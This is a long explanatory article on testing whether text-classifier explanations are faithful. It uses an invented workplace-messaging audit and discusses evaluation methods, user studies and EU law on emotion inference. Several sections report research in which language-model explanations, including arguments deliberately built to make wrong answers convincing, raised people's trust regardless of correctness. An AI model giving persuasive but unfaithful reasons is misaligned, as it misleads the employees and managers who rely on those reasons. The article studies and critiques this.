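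Real classifiers differ as much. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for one and mediocre for the other. Edin and colleagues suggest rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can reach:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

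Rescaling the deletion scores often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods for a single classifier. An employer comparing two suppliers' deletion scores therefore needs the rescaled figures, while one choosing between LIME and SHAP for its existing classifier probably doesn't need them.

### When deletion creates an effect

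Deletion can also exaggerate a word's importance. Without "still waiting", the reminder begins "on the numbers I asked for twice". If the training data contained few such fragments, the broken sentence may change the classifier's output, regardless of what the missing words meant. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that completely random explanations sometimes scored higher on removal tests than explanations that matched the known right answer.

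One early fix, called ROAR, removes the words that the explanation method marks as important from the training data and retrains the classifier, so that it learns from messages with gaps. However, the gaps can reveal the label. For example, if the method removes more words from frustrated messages than from calm ones, the retrained classifier can learn to identify frustration by counting gaps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that results from a retrained classifier do not apply to the one in use.

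Zheng and colleagues avoid the leak by giving the classifier one round of extra training with words masked at random. During the test, they never remove a larger share of the text than they masked in training. To check the method, they corrupted good explanations by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their measure recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. But the extra training still produces a different classifier, and a company that buys its labels from a supplier usually can't retrain the classifier.

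*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness so that an edit is a valid test only if the model's training included inputs of the kind it produces. Most deletion tests on commercial classifiers would fail this condition. It seems too strict for chat, since people do send fragments, but an auditor should at least try to keep the edited messages readable.

For prompted models, a simpler fix is to explain the edit in the prompt. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) replaces words with a redaction marker, tells the model what the marker means, and lets it answer "unknown". Because these instructions change the prompt, an auditor using this method should first check that unedited messages get the same labels with the instructions as without them.

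An auditor can also check whether the test can find a cause at all. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deletes only that word. Removing a positive word should make the model's output less positive. If the test can't detect such an obvious change, finding "no effect" on other messages is very weak evidence.

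### Keeping or adding the named words

Deletion shows whether the classifier needed certain words. *Sufficiency* measures whether those words are enough by themselves:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

The other symbols mean the same as before, and *m*(*r*)<sub>j</sub> is the probability of the label when the classifier receives only the named words. Low scores are good. For the reminder, "still waiting" has a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. On DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews, keeping only the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the label's probability by 0.093 on average, and keeping only random words lowered it by 0.330.

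The auditor should give the classifier an empty message before trusting a low score. Brom and Weigang found that one fine-tuned model made the same choice with no text as with the full text in 42% of cases, apparently because it had learned which labels were common. Almost any words will look sufficient for a label the classifier gives by default, as with anchors for neutral messages.

A two-word message is also an unusual input, so the auditor in the invented audit adds the listed phrases to 90 messages that the classifier left unflagged and readers consider neutral. The classifier then flags 54 of them. When the auditor instead adds control phrases of the same length, such as "still working" in place of "still waiting", the classifier flags 5. The auditor can conclude that adding a listed phrase is often enough to make the classifier flag an otherwise neutral message.

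This result also helps to interpret the deletion test. The phrases triggered a flag in 60% of the neutral messages, but deleting them removed the flag in only 40% of the messages that had them. One likely explanation is that people who write "still waiting" often complain in other words too, and either the phrase or the other words are enough to trigger the flag. Because the two tests used different messages, the auditor would have to delete words in combination to confirm this for any particular message.

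### Edited message pairs

To test whether the classifier responds to a phrase or to the complaint it expresses, the auditor needs pairs of natural messages that differ in one respect, because deleting or adding the phrase can't show this. Suppose the auditor takes 50 flagged messages with a listed phrase and writes two new versions of each. The first expresses the same complaint in other words, such as "I haven't had the numbers I asked for twice." The second uses the phrase in a message that no longer complains, such as "Still waiting on the numbers, no rush at all." A colleague who hasn't seen the labels confirms which versions still sound frustrated.

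If the classifier flags 41 of the versions with only the complaint and 14 of those with only the phrase "still waiting", it is mostly responding to the complaint. The auditor could then defend the explanation "flagged because the message repeats an earlier request", provided that the other edits supported it. The explanation "flagged because it says 'still waiting'" would overstate the effect of the phrase.

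Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used pairs on a larger scale in *LIBERTy*. One of their three datasets consists of simulated interviews between nurses and a human resources department, from which a model predicts how likely the nurse is to experience workplace violence. GPT-4o wrote each interview from a list of facts, including the nurse's age, department and seniority. To make a pair, the researchers changed one fact, updated any other facts that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the interview again with the same structure and personal details. This gave 1,317 pairs.

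The change in the model's prediction within each pair shows the true effect of the edited fact, so Toker and colleagues could score explanations against it. They measured how often an explanation correctly ranked the effects of two changes. The best method, which looks for a similar existing text where the fact is different, was right 76% of the time on the interviews. Asking a language model to rewrite the text with the new fact was right 58% of the time, not far above guessing.

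This result is a reason for care if auditors also use a language model to write their pairs, though perhaps not a reason to avoid doing so. In earlier work on restaurant reviews, where people had written the reference pairs, rewriting by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating a person's edit to a short text, whereas their own pairs also include the further effects of changing a fact. An employee who asks "would you have flagged it if I'd put it differently?" is asking about a simple edit, so a language model may still be useful for answering that question.

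Pairs can also reveal influences that no list of phrases would contain and that deleting frustrated phrases from a message would miss. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o was generally less sensitive than the fine-tuned models to details such as race and gender, probably because of its later training. On the nurse interviews, however, changing the nurse's race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than it affected those of the other four models.

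### Matching the test to the claim

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight established measures of faithfulness by the claim each one tests. Some test whether the classifier's output changes when the words named in the explanation are removed, and others test whether it stays about the same when only those words remain. Another group applies to explanations that give each word a score, and tests whether the scores predict how much the output changes.

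*Infidelity* belongs to this last group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the average squared gap between the predicted and actual change for each edit. In the earlier three-phrase example, the Shapley values differ by 0.19, 0.14 and 0.07 from the drops caused by deleting each phrase, so the infidelity for single deletions is about 0.02. A different set of edits would give a different figure. A product that displays attribution scores needs this test if users will read them as the effect of deleting a phrase.

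Shanklin and colleagues' main example comes from lending. An American lender that turns down an applicant must give its principal reasons, and official guidance says it may not omit any of them. A sufficiency test can't enforce this duty, because one reason may be enough for the decision while another goes unmentioned. The researchers examined a Wells Fargo procedure that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley values, and found that the legal setting justifies some of its choices and leaves others open. An employer should likewise decide whether it is promising a complete list of reasons or only one that mattered, and choose the test accordingly.

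### Requiring several tests at once

Since each test can pass a bad explanation, a stricter auditor could require several together. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for neural networks that predict missing labels in tables of data. They looked for simple rules that reproduce each network's predictions, such as "choose the class whose average example is closest". They called a rule faithful only if it met four conditions:

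1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
3. Its labels agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The best rule for TabPFNv2 met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets, and the best rule for TabICLv2 met them on 43. The rule for a third network, Mitra, had an average correlation of 0.89, which would have passed by itself, but Biloš and colleagues rejected the rule because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the network.

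The cut-offs are conventional, and small changes to those for correlation and accuracy altered the verdict on only a few datasets. The verdict depends more on how the datasets are combined. TabPFNv2's rule passed on most datasets individually, but on average it was 5.0 points less accurate than its network, a larger gap than Mitra's. Employers could face the same choice when deciding whether to judge a rule layer on all their messages together or channel by channel.

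The hypothetical rule layer would fail these thresholds. Its accuracy of 93% is within a point of the classifier's 92%, but its kappa and the correlation between its yes-or-no answers and the classifier's are both 0.59. Nobody has established that thresholds chosen for tabular data suit workplace messages, where even two careful readers may not reach a kappa of 0.8. Using several kinds of evidence still makes sense, because in this example anyone checking only accuracy would have approved a layer that misses 40% of the flags.

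Biloš and colleagues also swapped the rules between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, and accuracy fell by 33 to 40 points. An auditor can borrow this control by comparing the rule layer with another supplier's classifier. If the layer matches both classifiers equally well, it probably describes frustrated messages in general rather than the audited classifier. Biloš and colleagues claim only that the rules that passed reproduce the networks' behaviour, and state that these rules "are not claims about internal computation".

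An audit also applies only to the version of the classifier tested. Brom and Weigang compared two successive versions of the same commercial model, which made the same decision on about 99% of requests. They estimated that the most influential piece of text still changed in 9% to 10% of cases. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell customers that an update had left almost every label unchanged, even though many of the displayed reasons could be out of date.

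## Giving the explanation to employees, managers and investigators

An audit like the one at the invented company produces dozens of figures, and most readers need only a few of them. An employee disputing one flag doesn't need a kappa value, and an auditor needs more than one highlighted phrase. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) make the same point about lending in *AI Explainability 360*. A rejected applicant wants to know the reasons for the decision and what would reverse it, but a regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves.

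| Reader | What they have to decide | What helps them |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Whether to contest a flag, and on what grounds | The words that change the label when removed, and a way to object |
| Investigator | Which messages to read first | How often flags of this kind have been right |
| Manager | Whether a change in the team's score is worth asking about | The number of messages behind the score, the classifier's error rates, and the date of its last update |
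| Auditor | Whether the displayed reasons are true of the classifier | All the counts and test results, and permission to run the classifier again |

The keyword rule layer in the audit explained the classifier poorly, but it could still help an investigator decide what to read first. By the colleagues' labels, 100 of the 150 flags were right. The flag was right for 75 of the 90 flagged messages that contained a listed phrase (83%), but for only 25 of the 60 that didn't (42%). An investigator who can't read everything should start with those 90, then read the 40 unflagged messages that contain a listed phrase, because 20 of them are complaints the classifier missed. The screen should display "flags with this phrase are usually right" rather than "flagged because of this phrase", since the phrase is often not the reason for the flag.

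A manager looking at a team score is better served by message counts than by quoted phrases. Suppose the share of frustrated messages rises from 15% to 18% on a team that sends 200 messages a month. That is six more messages, which could easily be chance, and a list of words would not show this. Quoting phrases on a group dashboard can also do harm, because in a small team everyone may know who wrote "asked for twice".

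Arya and colleagues report that a bank's data scientists wanted to answer four questions for auditors about every model: which features matter most in general, which ones drove a particular decision, what smallest change would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. An employee mostly needs to know the smallest change. An anchor doesn't show this, because it gives the words that are enough to keep a label, not the edit that would remove it.

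### Can readers predict the classifier's labels?

If an explanation gives people a correct idea of how a classifier works, they should get better at predicting its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students took 39 tests in total and gave 2,166 responses. Some tests used short excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network had labelled positive or negative, and others used records of people's incomes.

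In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's labels and predicted its labels for new ones. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the other kind, they saw a text with its label and predicted what the model would do with an edited version, first without an explanation of the original label and then with one. Half the labels in the tests were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by working out the right answer.

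Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted the film-review model's output about 63% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed this accuracy and how well students thought it explained the model's output.

| Explanation of film-review labels | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | Students' rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
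| Anchors | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| The most similar typical review | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
| Edits leading to the opposite label | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| All four together | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect, so the study doesn't prove that the explanations are worthless for text, but it does make the earlier success of Anchors look less reliable. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did very well with anchors on income data, but they could decline to answer when the rule didn't apply. Hase and Bansal's participants had to answer every time, as a manager does when a new message arrives.

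In one example, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the model labelled it negative. The anchor did not help predict this change because it applied only to texts containing "bittersweet". Likewise, if the anchor for an employee's message were "still waiting", it would not show whether the message would have passed without those words.

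Users' ratings may be a poor basis for choosing an explanation. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted a model's output more accurately with explanations they had rated highly. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Predicting what the classifier will do is mainly an auditor's job, while managers and investigators have to make decisions about messages. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging an explanation by how much it improves such decisions. They first prove that a perfectly rational reader who had the text and the label would gain nothing from an explanation, because a program computes it from those two and can't add any information about the right answer. Explanations can therefore only help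 people who haven't read the text or have missed something in it.

The investigator's 150 flags illustrate the first case. Someone who accepts every flag without reading the messages is right 100 times. If they instead accept only the 90 flags with a listed phrase and dismiss the other 60, they are right 110 times (75 correct acceptances and 35 correct dismissals). The phrase therefore raises accuracy by about seven percentage points for someone who doesn't open the messages, but it may not help someone who does.

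Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, with help from an AI. Explanations, even those written by experts, changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People could already judge the reviews well, and the explanations added almost no information they had missed. Guo and colleagues say that a pilot without explanations would have predicted this result.

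The other experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights carry no information about the model's reasons, so most of the gain may have come from something else, such as closer reading. If a supplier reports that its highlights improve decisions, employers should ask how much random highlights improve them.

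Recognising polite irritation at work probably falls between these tasks in difficulty. It is harder than recognising praise for a beer, but colleagues have context that a stranger reading a hotel review lacks. An employer can easily check how well managers do by having a few of them label messages before they see any explanations. If their labels already agree with those of the sender's colleagues, showing them a reason is unlikely to improve their judgement, though the sender may still be entitled to one.

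### Reasons that look like mistakes

A faithful explanation sometimes includes a word that seems to contradict the classifier's prediction. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" counted towards positive, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counted towards negative in reviews of car products, because people rarely mention that a part fitted.

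They recruited 300 people online, divided them into six groups of 50, and showed each person four such words. Participants had to say which sentiment each word predicted, describe situations in which people would use it that way, and decide whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group got no help. Each of the others got a pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing the word, 50 sample reviews, a list of common phrases containing the word, or the chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

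Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart made them more accurate, but they didn't find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy, and they struggled to say why the word mattered. Sample reviews alone took longer to read and didn't significantly improve the choice of sentiment. The combinations worked best, improving both accuracy and people's opinion of the system. No version made people more confident in their answers.

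If impatient reminders in an office tend to end with "Thanks in advance", a classifier could learn to count "thanks" as negative. A manager who saw the word highlighted would suspect a fault. Showing how many negative messages in the archive contain "thanks", along with phrases such as "thanks in advance" and "thanks for finally sending this", would explain the highlight.

Qu and colleagues' classifiers scored each word separately, so "problems" pushed a review towards positive even in "problems with the zip". The phrase list correctly explained how this pattern arose in the training reviews, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier recognised the phrase "no more problems". A product's explanation for "thanks" should be that the word often appears in negative messages here, with no suggestion that the classifier understands sarcasm.

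A developer could use a language model instead of a survey to find which words are likely to puzzle readers when given as reasons for a classification, and add context only to those. Qu and colleagues asked a language model how positive 600 words would seem in a review, and its answers correlated at 0.91 with people's.

Readers try to make sense of an explanation even when it puzzles them. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants invented reasons why those words had mattered.

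### Do convincing but false reasons raise trust?

Explanations generally make people trust a system more. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people using an optimisation program scored higher on a trust questionnaire once they had explanations, whether these were rules, pictures or sentences. Rules raised scores on five of the questionnaire's six parts. This added trust would be welcome if false explanations raised trust less than true ones.

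The available evidence suggests that people don't reliably notice when an explanation is misleading. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), most participants based their trust on the explanation, and their trust scores were nearly the same whether it was harmless or designed to make a wrong answer convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two other 2026 studies in which people often found a language model's reasons persuasive even when its prediction was wrong.

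Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a set-up similar to a product in which one model assigns the label and another writes the reason. They showed 125 high-school graduates a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems and paid a bonus for judging the answers correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants also saw an argument, written by a different model, that the answer was right. Others saw arguments for and against it.

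| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer with an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues published.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table gives stronger evidence of this for right answers than for wrong ones. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14 points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 5, which could be chance with 25 people per group. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw no explanation. The arguments for and against look more promising, since they were the only version in the table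 with which people accepted fewer wrong answers than with no explanation.

A workplace product could copy this by showing what counted against the label as well as what counted for it, but the gain may not carry over. In the sentiment experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explaining both possible labels made no difference for book reviews and lowered accuracy by two points for beer reviews. Palod and colleagues also chose problems their participants couldn't solve, whereas a manager can read the message and judge it.

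Explanations can persuade experts too. Arya and colleagues describe a large company whose classifier sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with nearly 95% accuracy. Staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. With a new explanation method, experts considered about 80% of the explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, up from 40% with an earlier method similar to LIME, and said this helped to build trust. But they were judging whether the explanations sounded reasonable, and a reasonable-sounding explanation can also lead people to accept a mistake they should have corrected.

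### What workers think of emotion inference

Employees may not welcome an explanation even if it is accurate. In 2023 Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions at work, and the workers regarded it as a deep violation of privacy. Some expected to manage the feelings they displayed to keep their real ones private. Also in 2023, Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Respondents saw possible benefits, such as support for their wellbeing, but the risks they described outweighed these. They feared for their jobs and expected bias, particularly against people who are already marginalised. Some said they would adapt their behaviour to the software, and others said they would quit.

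Both studies covered emotion inference broadly, including from faces and voices, and many participants had to imagine being subject to the software. People might object less to a classifier that analyzes only text, or to one that reports only on groups.

Explanations can change how employees write. Once employees learn that "asked for twice" triggers a flag, some will write "just checking in again" instead. The classifier will then miss more complaints, and the employer will have taught its staff to hide them. This is a reason not to attach consequences to single messages. Suppliers sometimes use it to justify vague explanations, but that argument is weaker, because employees also guess at the triggers when nobody tells them, and may then avoid harmless words.

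### The European ban and its limit

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording of the ban doesn't specify a kind of data, but the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and movements. The Commission argues that this keeps the ban consistent with the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data.

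According to the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from the way a person types, or that monitors a team's mood from voices and images on video calls, but not software that infers emotions from written text to define an article's tone. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a classifier that receives only the words "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for twice", but it probably would if the supplier added typing speed as an input. The safety exception wouldn't apply, since the Commission says it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress.

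This reading isn't certain. The example in the guidelines is about an article, not a colleague's message, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines aren't binding. A court could give more weight to the wording of the ban. It could also cite the Act's stated concerns about unreliable inferences and the unequal power of employers and workers, which also apply to text.

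### High-risk systems and the right to an explanation

A text classifier outside the ban may still be "high-risk", a category that includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers and brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a law firm's summary, lists tools that assess performance or monitor behaviour among the Commission's examples. Another firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*, explains that low-impact operational tools can fall outside the category, but that a system that profiles individuals can't use the Act's exemption for minor uses. Software that alerts the human resources department to one person's messages is therefore very likely high-risk, while a dashboard of percentages for a large department is less likely to be.

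Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems of this type. The postponed rules include the employer's duty to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. A product already on the market by that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a word list with a language model might well count as such a change and bring an old product under the rules.

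Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an employer uses a high-risk system's output as the basis for a decision that seriously affects them. The employer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The 2026 regulation didn't amend Article 86, and the article isn't in the postponed chapter, so it has technically applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. An employee who relied on Article 86 today would probably face the argument that no system is formally high-risk until December 2027.

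### The procedure "actually applied"

Data protection law already offers a stronger basis. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

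The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

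The right covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects, so it doesn't cover a flag that a manager reads and ignores. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. An alert that nearly always leads to a disciplinary meeting could arguably qualify.

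The ruling was about credit, so applying it to message labels is a matter of interpretation. A supplier could reasonably argue on two grounds that a keyword rule layer meets the standard. First, an explanation such as "Flagged because it says 'still waiting'" is short and clear enough to satisfy the Court. Second, the classifier in the invented audit did respond to the listed phrases, since adding one to a neutral message triggered a flag 60% of the time.

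Neither argument seems sufficient. The Court asked for the procedure applied to this person's data. In that procedure, a neural network scored the message and compared the score with a threshold. The rule layer ran afterwards and had no part in it. For 54 of the 90 flags with a displayed phrase, deleting the phrase left the flag in place. Telling those 54 senders that the phrase was the reason would suggest that different wording would have avoided the flag, but the employer's own test showed otherwise.

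The layer could still supply phrases to test. If the employer deleted each phrase, reran the classifier, and showed the phrase only when the flag disappeared, the explanation would take the form that the Court suggested. This would work for 36 of the 150 flags in the audit, and the other 114 would need a different explanation. A classifier that is a word list is much easier to explain, because a plain summary of its calculation describes the procedure it applies.

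American law requires less. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers that monitor email or internet use to notify staff. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. An employer can comply with these notice laws without explaining any particular label.

### A notice for the late numbers

Suppose the invented reminder has received a negative label, and its sender asks why. As in the earlier example, the label survives the deletion of "still waiting" but not of "asked for twice". The employer could send this notice (the remaining details are invented too):

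> The software labelled your message "negative". The label depended on the words "asked for twice" and changed to "neutral" when we removed them. It also changed when we shortened the sentence to "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for." It stayed "negative" when we removed five other three-word phrases, one at a time. We ran each version ten times on 4 December 2026, using the version of the software that labelled your message, and got the same results every time. These tests don't show how you felt, or whether the label is fair. Colleagues who read 150 other messages with this label agreed with it for 100 of them. We don't know why the software responds to these words, and other changes to your message might also alter the label. Nobody may take action on this label without reading your message and hearing from you. If you think it is wrong, you can reply to this notice and a person outside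 your team will review it.

The notice reports that the label depended on the wording, which the employer tested, and the sender can ask to see the test repeated. It doesn't state that the sender was impatient or that the software "thought" so. It includes the shortened sentence in case the classifier reacted to the broken grammar left by the deletion. The notice should also give the figure of 100 out of 150, because a tested reason makes a label look more reliable than it is.

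A program can run the tests and fill in the notice for each flag. Brom and Weigang's combination tests cost well under a cent per decision. The employer also needs wording for messages in which several phrases each support the label. For "Still waiting on the numbers, and this is the third time I've asked", the notice could read, "Removing either complaint alone left the label unchanged, but removing both changed it to 'neutral'." If the tests find no words that change the label, the notice should say that the employer tried to find the reason and could not, and a manager should treat the flag as unexplained.
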